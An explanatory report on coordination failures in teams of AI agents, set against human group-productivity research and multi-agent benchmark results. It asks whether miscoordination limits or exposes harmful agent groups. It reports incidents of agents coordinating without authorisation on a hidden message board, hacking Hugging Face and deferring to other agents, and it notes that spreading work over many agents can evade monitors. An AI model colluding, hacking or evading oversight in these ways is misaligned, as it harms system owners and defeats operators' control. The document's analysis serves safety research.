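# Coordination failures among AI agents: what they mean for risk and detection

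## What is a coordination failure, and why might it matter for safety?

A coordination failure occurs when each member of a group could do its own part, but the joint result is worse because of how the members' work fits together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a set of programming tasks for pairs of AI agents, describes a simple example. Two agents each had a feature to add to the same program. Each feature was small enough for one agent to build, and the researchers had already written a version of the program that contained both, so the two were compatible. The agents worked on separate copies and could send each other messages. One announced that it would edit a certain file and call a function that its partner was writing. The partner announced exactly where its own code would go. Although both agents had the information they needed, the first went ahead as if the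 partner's code would never exist, and the merge failed when the researchers tried to combine the two copies.

Human teams often fail in this way, and usually lose only time and money. Among AI agents, such failures could also affect safety. Some researchers worry that a group of agents could do harm that a single agent could not. A group that coordinates poorly might do less harm or be easier to catch, though neither is obvious.

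### Agents, teams and swarms

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a web browser. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and plans again. The report defines a multi-agent system as one with more than one agent, where the agents can affect what each other does or knows. They can do this by sending messages, or by reading and writing the same file without ever addressing each other. The agents can share a design. An operator (the person or organisation running them) can start a hundred copies of the same agent, and each copy will have its own working record and behave as a separate entity.

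Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found many agents, but few that anyone had deliberately connected. Coding was the main exception, because commercial coding tools already start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Elsewhere, agents working for different people in the same organisation might encounter each other through a shared document or calendar.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) names the usual ways of combining agents. Independent agents work in parallel without communicating. In a centralized team, a lead agent, or orchestrator, directs the workers and checks their results. Members of a decentralized team communicate as peers, and a hybrid team has both a leader and direct channels between workers. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives examples. To search software for security flaws, the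 company's researchers assigned independent agents to separate sections of code. In another trial, they gave 45 agents an identical prompt and a shared forum. For a larger project, building a computer game, they tried naming one agent "CEO" and telling the rest to take assignments from it.

Groups like the 45 are now often called swarms. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the word's older meaning to research on flocks of many simple agents, such as the simulated ants of ant colony optimization, where the interesting behaviour appears at a scale beyond the reasoning of any single member. The word is now used more loosely for many agents that work at once and can influence one another, with or without a leader, and whose members may be very capable on their own.

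### Coordination and its costs

Coordination means managing the dependencies between pieces of work that different agents or people do, which includes deciding who does what (task allocation). How much coordination a job needs depends on its interdependence, which is how much each member's work relies on or changes the work of the others. Anthropic's two projects differ sharply in interdependence. An agent that misses a security flaw leaves the other agents' findings intact, while an agent that writes the combat rules for a game can break the work of whoever is writing the characters.

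That second kind of damage is interference, where one agent's work spoils another's even though each would have succeeded alone. Duplicated work is a different problem, because nothing breaks but the group does the same work twice for one result.

Coordination also has a cost when it succeeds, in time, in messages and in the errors that joint work adds to the work itself. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* captures the computational part of this cost as an overhead:

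overhead = (T_team − T_solo) / T_solo × 100%

Here T_solo is the computation one agent uses on the task, and T_team is the computation the team uses. A team that uses three times as much computation as a single agent has an overhead of 200%. The measure counts only computation, so a team can have a low overhead and still produce a program that does not run.

The usual way to tell a coordination failure from a lack of skill is to give the whole job to a single agent as well. That agent's score is the solo baseline, and the coordination gap is the solo baseline minus the team's score on the same workload. An agent that cannot write the code at all will fail both alone and in a team, so the gap will be close to zero. A large gap means that adding the second agent introduced the difficulty. The test is fairly strict, because a team that scores no better than one agent may still be worth using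 for its speed.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the most widely used classification of group failures. It sorts cases by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same objectives.

Miscoordination arises when cooperation is desirable and the agents share an objective but cannot align their behaviour to reach it. Agents share an objective only if they succeed or fail together, as teammates do, so two agents competing for a prize that only one can win do not qualify. Agents that share an objective can still fail if they choose different solutions that are good individually but incompatible. For example, driving on the left or the right is safe, provided everyone picks the same side. The failed merge in *CooperBench* is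 an example of miscoordination.

Conflict covers agents whose objectives overlap only in part. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome in such a setting that leaves room to make one agent better off without making another worse off. A war fits the definition, and so does an overfished lake. (If the objectives are completely opposed, no such room exists, since one side's gain is the other's loss.)

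Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants. The textbook example is firms agreeing to keep prices high. Most definitions also require secrecy, and many require that the parties intend the result. Both conditions are hard to apply to software, and the victim's loss is the same whether or not they are met. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) discusses a definition that drops them, under which agents collude against a victim if they act to benefit jointly at the victim's expense.

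Two of the three categories, miscoordination and collusion, can occur in the same group at the same time. Hammond and colleagues allow for colluding agents with complementary interests, which they call "jointly misaligned". Such agents are cooperating when they should not, but they also share a goal and face the ordinary problems of a team. They have to divide the work, keep track of what the others have done and avoid wrecking it.

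The skill that prevents miscoordination can also enable collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) treats miscoordination as a "proper failure", in which agents miss their objectives, and recommends technical remedies such as communication standards and better error handling. It attributes collusion and conflict to the agents' incentives, so better standards will not remove these problems. The argument can be extended, because a good communication standard is as useful to a colluding group as to an obedient one. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson finds this tension in how developers now train agents to work as subordinates of an orchestrator. This training suits large assigned projects, but according to Anderson, OpenAI believes it also helped make its agents defer to other agents in an incident where they should not have been in contact at all.

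Coordination among AI agents is sanctioned when their operators asked for it or allowed it, and unsanctioned when the agents work together in a way their operators did not permit. The leading example of unsanctioned coordination is an incident in which OpenAI agents used a message board nobody had authorised. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counts about 1,200 agents on the board. The incident included a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face.

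Whether coordination is sanctioned does not determine whether it is harmful. Two agents might swap tips without permission and merely finish their assigned work sooner. By contrast, Anderson recalls that the hacking group GTG-1002 broke a spying campaign into innocent-looking pieces and had copies of Anthropic's model Claude carry them out. Those agents did harm while coordinating exactly as their operators wished. The term "collusion" is best kept for unsanctioned coordination that serves the agents' ends against those of their operators or the public.

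### Two claims and two rival views

Coordination failures might matter for safety, first, because they may limit the harm a group of agents can do. A thousand agents do a thousand times the damage of one only if their efforts add up. If they repeat or undo each other's work, or use up their steps on messages, the total damage grows more slowly than the number of agents, and past some size it might stop growing. Multiplying one agent's abilities by the number of copies would then overestimate the danger.

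This claim has no obvious source. Hammond and colleagues come closest when they say that human coordination limits the speed and adaptability of hacking teams. But they are contrasting these teams with AI agents, which they expect will find it easier to plan as they go, collude and split up tasks to get past defences.

The second claim is that coordination makes a group of agents easier to detect, especially when they coordinate badly. Agents that work together have to pass something between them, such as messages, files or changes to a shared system. A monitor, which is a person or program that reads agents' actions, messages or reasoning to find misconduct, can look for these exchanges. Poor coordination would leave extra traces, such as the same question sent five times or several agents attempting the same break-in.

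Nobody seems to have defended this claim in full either, and there are published reasons to doubt it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) warns that spreading activity over many agents can help an adversary evade oversight. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) notes that human cartels leave minutes and explicit agreements, whereas agents with the same training data may behave alike without any exchange, so a monitor has to distinguish coordination from correlation. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), a study of coding teams, notes that coordination decides whether a team succeeds but is invisible in its output, so a monitor that inspected only the finished work would miss it.

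The two claims depend on each other. A group could send as few messages as possible to escape notice, but its members would then know less about each other's work, which would presumably worsen the problems described in the first claim.

An objection to both views is that coordination failures are temporary. Hammond and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect less miscoordination as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. Agents built on the same underlying model may also be better at predicting each other. Hammond and colleagues are less optimistic about conflict and collusion, which stem from the agents' goals and may get worse as agents become more capable. If they are right, any limit that miscoordination places on a harmful group will weaken just as its members become more dangerous individually. Anthropic's researchers are more guarded and see nothing to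 suggest that the failures are permanent or that they will go away on their own. A temporary limit would still be useful if it weakened slowly, since people could learn from small, visible harms before larger ones became possible.

The other rival view is that coordination failures are themselves dangerous. Hammond and colleagues argue that capable agents can together cause a disaster even when each is faithful to the person it works for, however similar their objectives are. Two self-driving cars may collide even though both have every reason not to. Anthropic adds the case of agents with contradictory instructions that sabotage each other's work. This is conflict in the vocabulary above, though the distinction may matter little to the owner of the damaged system. These cases don't refute the first claim, since agents that overwrite each other's files will spoil a hacking campaign as well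 as a hospital's records. But they do show that "groups of agents are safe" doesn't follow from "agents coordinate badly".

### Assigned tasks and agents' own projects

Agents can fail at a task their operators set or at a project of their own, and these failures are easy to confuse. Nearly all benchmarks measure performance on assigned tasks, but the claims about risk and detection are most interesting for agents acting without permission.

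A poor score on assigned work cannot simply be carried over to a rogue group, because the group's circumstances can make coordination either harder or easier. In an assigned task, the operators normally supply the means of working together. *CooperBench* gave each agent its feature and gave the pair a messaging tool. Agents with a project of their own have to find each other first. In the Hugging Face incident, Anderson notes, an agent set up the message board out of filenames in a compromised software store. Such agents may also have to hide what they are doing, which no ordinary benchmark includes. However, they can choose a project that splits into independent parts, and they may need only one success. A pair in *CooperBench* scores only if both features work in the merged program, whereas a group trying to break into a network can fail a hundred times and still succeed by finding one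 way in.

Tests that come closer are rare. Anderson looked through system cards, the documents developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Apart from some basic capability tests for Anthropic's Opus 5, the only multi-agent evaluation Anderson found was a business competition called Vending Bench Arena. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) is an exception among research papers. It simulates groups of agents with malicious goals, some under a leader that assigns tasks and some whose members observe and imitate each other, and compares the harm they do with that of agents acting alone. But the researchers chose the goal, and most of what is known about agents that take up a harmful project unprompted comes from incidents.

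## Why do human teams lose output as they grow?

Groups usually get less done than their members' abilities would suggest. Steiner (1966), in *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity*, complained that researchers often confused what groups accomplish with what they are able to accomplish. The gap between the two is process loss. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, a textbook chapter, give the usual equation:

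actual performance = potential performance − process losses + process gains

A team's potential output is what its members would produce if they worked separately and someone then combined their work in the best possible way. Coordination can therefore only reduce output from that level. A team can exceed it only if its members try harder or think better together than alone.

As a team grows, output per person may fall while total output keeps rising, or total output may fall too. Only a fall in total output would limit what a group can do, and researchers find it much less often.

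### How the task sets the potential

Steiner sorted tasks by how they combine the members' work. In an additive task, such as several people pulling a weight, the group's result is the sum of the contributions, so twice as many people should produce twice the pull.

A disjunctive task needs only one good answer, so the best member sets the team's potential. If each of n members has an independent chance p of solving a problem, the chance that at least one solves it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.5, that is 75% for two people and 87.5% for three. With twenty, success is nearly certain, so a twenty-first person adds almost nothing. Returns diminish even sooner if the members think alike, because they get stuck in the same places.

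In a conjunctive task, every member has to succeed. A party of roped climbers reaches the summit only if all of them get past the overhang. If each of n climbers has probability p of getting past it, the party's chance is pⁿ. Ten climbers who each have a 90% chance will all get past only 35% of the time. The group's potential therefore shrinks as it grows, even if nobody makes a coordination mistake.

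Steiner also distinguished divisible tasks, which members can split into different subtasks, from unitary ones, in which everyone does the same thing. Dividing the work can help a group with a conjunctive task. In a climbing team, for example, the stronger members can go first, fix the ropes and help the others over. The paired programming tasks in *CooperBench* were conjunctive and divisible, since both features had to work but each agent built only one.

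Groups can fall short even on disjunctive tasks, because they have to recognise the right answer when a member has it. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe a 1954 experiment by Torrance with three-man US Air Force crews. When the pilot had the correct solution before the discussion, about one crew in ten failed to adopt it. When the gunner, who had the lowest status, had it, a third failed to. This loss is smaller when a correct answer is obvious once proposed.

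### Ropes and shouting

Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, collected the first well-known data on group output in the 1880s. *Ringelmann rediscovered* (Kravitz and Martin, 1986) reports that he was studying how workers could best push or pull a load, and that comparing groups with individuals was a secondary interest. *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latané, Williams and Harkins, 1979) gives the figures that later made him famous. One man pulled with an average force of 63 kg. Three pulled 160 kg, compared with 189 kg for the sum of their solo efforts, and eight pulled 248 kg instead of 504 kg.

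Ringelmann mostly blamed poor coordination, and Steiner found a pattern that seemed to support him. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair is a chance for two people to pull at different moments or in different directions. Three people, who form 3 pairs, lost 29 kg, and eight people, who form 28 pairs, lost 256 kg, so both groups lost between 9 and 10 kg per pair. The pattern cannot continue as groups grow, because at that rate a team of fifteen would exert no force.

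Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974) tested the explanation in *The Ringelmann Effect*. They built a frame with footrests and a taut rope, so that nobody slipped or pulled at an angle, and had 102 students pull alone and in groups of up to six. Pairs reached 91% of the sum of their solo pulls, groups of three 82% and groups of six 78%. In a second study, 36 blindfolded men each pulled alone while believing that up to five others were pulling behind them. Those others worked for the experimenters and only swayed the rope and made sounds of effort. The men's force still fell to 85% of its solo level with two supposed partners and 86% with five. Since no one else was pulling, poor coordination could not have caused the drop, so the men must have been trying less hard.

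Latané and colleagues named this social loafing and looked for it in a different task. They first had eight groups of six students clap and cheer as loudly as they could. Sound pressure per person fell to 71% of the solo level in pairs, 51% in fours and 40% in sixes. These figures alone are poor evidence of loafing, because physics could account for the whole drop. Sounds that are out of step add up in power, not pressure, so n equally loud people produce only √n times the pressure of one. Pressure per person would therefore fall to 71%, 50% and 41% even if everyone tried as hard as they did alone.

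Their second experiment avoided the problem. Students wore blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of a shouting crowd, so nobody could tell who else was shouting. On some trials a student shouted alone but believed that one or five others had joined in.

| Task and group size | Real group, % of solo level | Alone, but believing in a group, % of solo level |
|---|---|---|
| Rope pulling, 3 people | 82 | 85 |
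| Rope pulling, 6 people | 78 | 86 |
| Shouting, 2 people | 66 | 82 |
| Shouting, 6 people | 36 | 74 |

The right-hand column shows the effect of lost motivation, and the difference between the columns is roughly the effect of coordination. Latané and colleagues concluded that each cause accounted for about half of the loss in shouting. In rope pulling, motivation accounts for 15 of the 18 points lost by groups of three, and for 14 of the 22 lost by groups of six. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck cite Ingham and colleagues as showing that rope-pulling losses come largely from poor coordination, but these numbers do not support that. The results don't give a general ratio, because shouting has a large "coordination loss" due to how sound waves add, while Ingham's apparatus removed much of the slipping and crooked pulling that Ringelmann's workers probably dealt with.

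In these experiments, each person contributed less as the group grew, but total output kept rising. Six people clapping and cheering made 2.4 times as much sound pressure as one. The closest example of a ceiling is an anecdote that Ingham and colleagues repeat, about a canoe with 24 paddlers that went round a Berlin lake no faster than a canoe with eight. Examples of a falling total come from work whose parts must fit together.

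### Brooks's law

*The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975), an essay collection by a former manager of large software projects at IBM, argued against measuring work in man-months. The unit implies that two people working for six months get as much done as six people working for two. Brooks accepted this for picking cotton, where the workers don't need to talk to each other. At the other extreme, bearing a child takes nine months and adding people can't shorten it. Much debugging is similar because each step depends on the one before.

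People can divide up most software work, but they then have to communicate about the parts. If every part needs separate coordination with every other part, the effort grows with the number of pairs. Three workers form 3 pairs, ten form 45 and thirty form 435. Newcomers also need training, and the work of training them grows in proportion to their number.

Brooks gives the example of a manager who estimates a project at 12 man-months and assigns three people to it for four months. The first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one. If only that quarter was underestimated, 9 man-months of work remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people to make five. One of the three experienced workers spends the third month training them, which leaves two people doing the planned work. At the end of that month, the five people have one month left to do 7 man-months of work, plus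 whatever the team lost by redividing the job. They will finish about as late as the original three would have. Adding still more people at that point makes things worse.

Brooks drew his law from this: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He called it an outrageous oversimplification and based it on experience and arithmetic, not an experiment. Steve McConnell, another writer on software projects, objected in *Brooks' Law Repealed* (1999) that late, chaotic projects are usually much further from completion than their managers think, so new people have time to become useful. The law is most likely to hold when a project really is near its end and its work is hard to divide.

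### Where dependencies come from

The number of pairs is an upper limit on the links a team needs, because few jobs link every worker to every other. A team of ten needs only nine links if nine members report to the tenth, or if the members work in a line and each passes work to the next.

The sociologist James Thompson described three patterns of interdependence between an organization's units in *Organizations in Action* (1967). In pooled interdependence, each unit contributes to the whole without touching the others' work, like the branches of a bank. In sequential interdependence, one unit's output is the next unit's input. In reciprocal interdependence, outputs flow both ways, so each unit has to keep adjusting to the other. Thompson argued that fixed rules are enough to coordinate the first pattern, while the second needs plans and the third needs continual communication, which takes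 the most effort.

*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) describes several kinds of links between activities. Two activities may need the same scarce resource, or one may have to produce something the other uses, and deliver it on time and in a usable form. Some activities have to happen at the same time, and others must not. Each kind of link needs its own remedy, such as a queue for the scarce resource or an agreed format for the product. More talk does not help with all of them. If two people need the only test machine at once, one has to wait, however long they discuss it.

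### A model with numbers

The universal scalability law puts waiting and communication into one formula. Neil Gunther, a specialist in computer performance, devised it to predict how much faster a system becomes as it gains processors, and it can serve as a rough model of a team:

C(N) = N / (1 + s(N − 1) + kN(N − 1))

C(N) is the output of N workers, measured in units of what one worker produces alone. The term with s covers contention, or waiting for something that only one worker can use at a time. In Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck's human example, groups that brainstorm together hardly ever produce as many ideas as the same number of people working in separate rooms, mainly because only one person can speak at a time. The loss disappears when members type into a shared chat. The term with k covers the effort of keeping workers consistent with each other. It contains N(N − 1), which is twice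 the number of pairs, so it grows roughly with the square of the team's size.

The values in this example, s = 0.05 and k = 0.01, are illustrative and do not come from measurements of any team.

| Workers | Output with waiting only (k = 0) | Output with waiting and pairwise costs (k = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 2.7 |

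If workers lose time only to waiting, each extra worker adds less than the last, but total output never falls. It approaches 1/s, which here is 20 times the output of one worker. When pairwise coordination also takes time, output peaks at N = √((1 − s)/k), here just under ten workers. Beyond that point, each new worker reduces the others' output by more than he or she contributes.

The best team size depends strongly on k. If better tools cut k to a tenth of its value, the best size rises to about 31 workers and their output to about 9. Splitting the team helps even more if the job allows it. Three groups of ten produce about 12.8 in total if the groups never need to consult each other, compared with 2.7 for a single group of thirty.

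With these values, the model implausibly predicts that a hundred workers would together produce slightly less than one person alone. Real people would stop answering messages or form smaller groups long before output fell that far, so k depends partly on how they choose to organise the work. A coordination ceiling is therefore fixed only where the task requires everyone to keep in touch with everyone else.

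### Facts that stay with one person

The scalability law accounts for the time a team spends communicating, but not for communication that fails. Groups often talk at length and still fail to combine what their members know.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. They wrote 16 facts about each candidate. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, B and C each had four of both, and the remaining facts were neutral. In some groups every member read all the facts, while in others each member read only some of them, though the four together had the full set.

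In one version, each student saw two of A's eight good points and all four of A's bad points. Each also saw all four of B's good points but only one of B's four bad points. B therefore looked better to each student, and they could see that A was better only by pooling their facts. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

Groups whose members had all read everything chose candidate A 83% of the time. When the information was divided among members, groups tended to choose whichever candidate most members had preferred at the start. Tests of the students' memory before and after the discussion suggested that talking had reinforced their distorted pictures of the candidates.

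Stasser and Titus explain this partly by chance, since a fact that all the members know has more opportunities to come up. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it. In a group of four, a fact that everyone knows comes up 76% of the time, and a fact that only one person knows comes up 30% of the time. In a group of eight, the shared fact comes up 94% of the time and the unshared one still comes up 30% of the time, so shared facts take up more of the discussion as the group grows. People also tend to recall and argue for points that favour the candidate they already like, which adds to the problem.

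In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. These groups also talked more about shared facts than unshared ones, yet only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck point out that even a fact someone does mention may have little influence, since people trust information more when they already hold it themselves. They also found that initial disagreement helps, even when nobody starts with the right answer, because the members then discuss the evidence for longer before they decide.

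### Groups that beat their best member

There is also good evidence that groups can outperform their best member. Michaelsen, Watson and Black (1989), in *A realistic test of individual versus group consensus decision making*, had students take course tests alone and then immediately retake them in groups, with both scores counting towards their grades. 215 of the 222 groups scored higher than their best member had alone.

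Tindale and Larson (1992), in *Assembly bonus effect or typical group performance?*, analysed the data question by question and were less impressed. The groups never scored as high as they would have if they had got every question right that at least one member had answered correctly alone. A group can fall short of this level and still beat its best member. If one student knows the answers to questions 1 to 6 and another knows 4 to 10, the better of them scores 7 and their combined knowledge is worth 10. A group score of 9 beats the best member but includes a process loss of one point. For judging what a group can do, the score of 9 matters more than the lost point.

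Some groups do better than we would expect from this kind of pooling. Laughlin and colleagues (2006), in *Groups Perform Better Than the Best Individuals on Letters-to-Numbers Problems*, gave people a code in which ten letters stood for ten digits. Groups of three, four or five needed fewer attempts to crack it than the best of the same number of people working separately. But groups of five did no better than groups of three.

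Groups seem to gain an advantage over individuals as tasks become more complex. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) had people assign students to rooms under various constraints, and made the problem harder in steps while keeping everything else the same. Interacting groups were more efficient than the most efficient individual among an equal number working alone, but only on the complex versions. This fits poorly with the idea that interdependence mainly causes losses. A complex problem has more dependencies to manage, but there are also more mistakes for a second person to catch and more places to look for a solution.

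*An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (2016), by Mao and colleagues, tested larger teams, of up to 32 people, on a job that online volunteers and paid workers have long done: mapping disasters from social-media reports. People in teams put in less effort than people working independently, much as Latané and colleagues would have predicted. But they also collaborated more as the teams grew, which more than made up for the lost effort, and the largest teams outperformed an equal number of independent workers.

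Most of the older experiments probably make groups look worse than they are. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck note that these experiments typically put strangers together at random for one or two attempts at a task. Teams at work have time to learn who knows what, and Erez and Somech found hardly any loafing among people who had known each other for at least six months.

### Which causes could affect AI agents?

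Of the reasons human teams lose output as they grow, dependencies between subtasks are the most likely to apply to AI agents too, because they are part of the task. If one part of a program has to call another, their interfaces must match, whether people or agents write them.

Unshared information should also be a problem for AI agents. Copies of one model start with the same general knowledge, but what one agent finds in a file stays in its own working record until the agent shares it. Stasser and Titus's chance argument doesn't depend on human psychology, so it applies to any group whose members mention only some of what they know. Researchers have begun to test groups of AI agents with hidden profiles.

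Communication will probably burden AI agents differently than it burdens human teams. Agents that write to a shared board can all post at once, which removes the wait to speak that hampers brainstorming in human groups. But they still have to read the posts. If each of 30 agents writes one message to all the others, the agents must read messages 870 times in total, and each reading uses computation and takes up space in the reader's context.

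Loafing may not occur in AI agents. It is usually explained by people saving their strength or expecting no credit for hard work, and agents don't get physically tired. But work can still go undone if each agent assumes that another is handling it. That would be a coordination failure, which better task allocation could fix.

Slow training is the human problem that agents seem best placed to avoid. An operator can start a new copy with the same skills as the old ones and hand it the project's files. Without the month of training in Brooks's example, five workers would have 10 man-months available over the remaining two months to do 9 man-months of work. They would finish on time if redividing the job and communicating about it took less than one man-month.

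## How much do AI agents lose by working together?

Teams of AI agents do much worse than a single agent on some tasks and better on others. In a broad comparison at equal computing budgets, teams scored up to 81% higher on financial research and up to 70% lower on a planning game. The size of the loss also depends on what the single agent is given, and some of the most striking figures come from comparisons that favour the single agent.

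### What makes a comparison fair?

A coordination gap is easiest to interpret when one agent can nearly always do the whole task. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore tested pairs of agents only on puzzles they expected a single agent to solve. But these tests leave out the jobs that most need a team, such as those with more material than one agent can read.

Three agents that each work as long as one agent use three times as much computing power, and a single agent might also do better with that much. Researchers therefore often give the team and the single agent the same budget of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, but they have to decide which tokens to count. In a pilot with customer-service agents for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) found that a single agent read 57 tokens for every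 one it wrote. A limit on all tokens would mostly have penalised the team for reading the same instructions several times, so Yang and Shi limited only the tokens that the agents wrote, including their hidden reasoning.

With a limited budget, Yang and Shi's team scored 13 and 22 points below the single agent in two cases where an earlier rule predicted that a team would help. When they removed the limit, the team at best matched the single agent, and used 5.5 times as many tokens to do so.

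The last choice is what each agent sees. Sun and colleagues took their design from *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), which compared one agent that saw a whole maze with two copies of the same model that each saw part of it and had to talk to each other. This is a demanding standard for the pair, because an ideal agent with the whole maze could work out anything they could and so would never do worse. But if the single agent also saw only half the maze, the pair would look far better, since neither half contains the answer.

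The fully informed baseline is the right one for an operator who could give all the files to one agent. It is less relevant when the information is split across machines or people and no single agent can reach it all.

### Gains and losses by type of task

Kim, Gu and colleagues compared a single agent with independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid teams in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the 2026 journal version of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested 260 combinations of model, setup and benchmark, using six benchmarks, two of which were missing one model. Most teams had three working agents. Prompts and tools stayed the same, and the single agents and the teams had the same average budget of 4,800 tokens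 per attempt.

The changes in this table are relative to the single agent's score, so a rise from 35% to 63% appears as +81%.

| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 35% | +81% centralized, +57% independent |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | +9% decentralized, −35% independent |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | +6% decentralized, −11% independent |
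| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | +2% independent, −19% centralized |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52% | −2% hybrid, −15% independent |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 57% | −39% hybrid, −70% independent |

Across all benchmarks and team structures, the average change was −0.3%, so teams were neither better nor worse in general. The result depended most on whether the task could be split into parts. In the financial tasks, one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A PlanCraft task, by contrast, is a short chain of steps. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every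 agent could already see the inventory.

Because the budgets were equal, this waste left the teams fewer tokens for each turn. A single agent took 7.2 turns per task on average and a hybrid team took 44.3. If both spend 4,800 tokens, the single agent has about 670 per turn and the hybrid team about 110. Part of the measured loss therefore comes from having too few tokens to reason with on each turn, which a larger budget would relieve.

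The best coding agents lost nearly half their capability when they worked in pairs on *CooperBench*, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*. The losses on software repairs were small by comparison.

Independent teams did worst on five of the six benchmarks, partly because a final step joined the agents' answers without comparing them or taking a vote. One agent's mistake therefore went straight into the result. These scores are a poor guide to how well groups do when they can try several answers and keep whichever works.

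Kim and colleagues also estimated how much each structure amplifies errors. Compared with a single agent, the factor was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized ones. These factors are estimates, from the agents' working records, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The difference in failed tasks was much smaller, with independent teams failing 63% of the time and single agents 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. The ranking of the four structures suggests that an orchestrator catches mistakes before they spread. Centralized teams lost track of earlier facts in 8% of cases, compared with 16–25% for single agents.

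### When is one agent good enough?

Teams have less to add when a single agent already does well. Kim and colleagues put the turning point at a solo score of about 45%. It comes from a formula that they fitted to all 260 results, in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the solo score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The expression reaches zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. Above that, the formula predicts that more agents will lower the score.

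Kim and colleagues tested the rule on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. In 15 of 16 cases, it correctly predicted whether the best of the four team structures would beat the single agent. But each case used only 20 tasks, so the individual scores are uncertain by about 20 points.

The exact figure of 45% deserves little weight. The 95% interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the turning point could be well above or below 45%. The 0.236 is also no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for how similar results from the same benchmark are. The finding that remains significant after this correction is that solo scores predict scores overall, which mostly means that teams do well on tasks where single agents do well. Kim and colleagues describe the threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

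The full formula fits modestly, explaining about 37% of the variation in held-out results, or 41% when model ability is measured from the benchmarks themselves. A much simpler formula, using only the model's general ability and the numbers of tools and agents, explains 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination add almost nothing. The full formula is better at ranking team structures than at predicting results. It picked the best structure in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% for guessing. But for each of three newer models on web research, it wrongly predicted that a hybrid team would do best.

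Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule on agents that talk to customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. They compared a single agent with a centralized team in about 7,950 simulated conversations. In the team, an orchestrator spoke to the customer, a second agent used the database and a third advised on company policy. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed their validity checks, and tied in the other. In the main analysis, the team scored an average of 28 points lower.

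Some of that loss came from poor team design. The orchestrator planned without seeing descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent failed to carry out about three quarters of the orchestrator's orders for changes exactly as written. In the combination that ended in a tie, using a different model to play the simulated customer gave the team a 10-point lead. The result is strong evidence against assuming that any team will help a weak agent, but weaker evidence about what a well-designed team could do.

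### Information spread over many agents

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of 2 to 100 agents on 30 tasks in which each agent held an equal share of the data. The easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number in the data, only require the agents to combine their results. Medium tasks, such as calculating running totals, mainly require each agent to get information from its neighbours. The hardest tasks, such as sorting all the numbers into one list, may require information from every agent. The agents communicated through direct messages, broadcasts or shared files, and chose what to share.

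Liu and colleagues measure the loss as a relative coordination cost:

cost = 1 − SR(k) / SR(1)

SR(k) is the success rate of a team of k agents, and SR(1) is that of a single agent with all the data. On the hardest tasks, a single agent running GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, succeeded 60% of the time, while a team of ten sharing the same data succeeded 9% of the time. The team therefore lost 1 − SR(10)/SR(1) = 1 − 9/60 = 85% of the single agent's success rate.

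| Agents | Single agent, hardest tasks | Team, hardest tasks | Cost, hardest tasks | Cost, easiest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 41% | 49% | 15% |
| 10 | 60% | 9% | 85% | 33% |
| 50 | 27% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| 100 | 10% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

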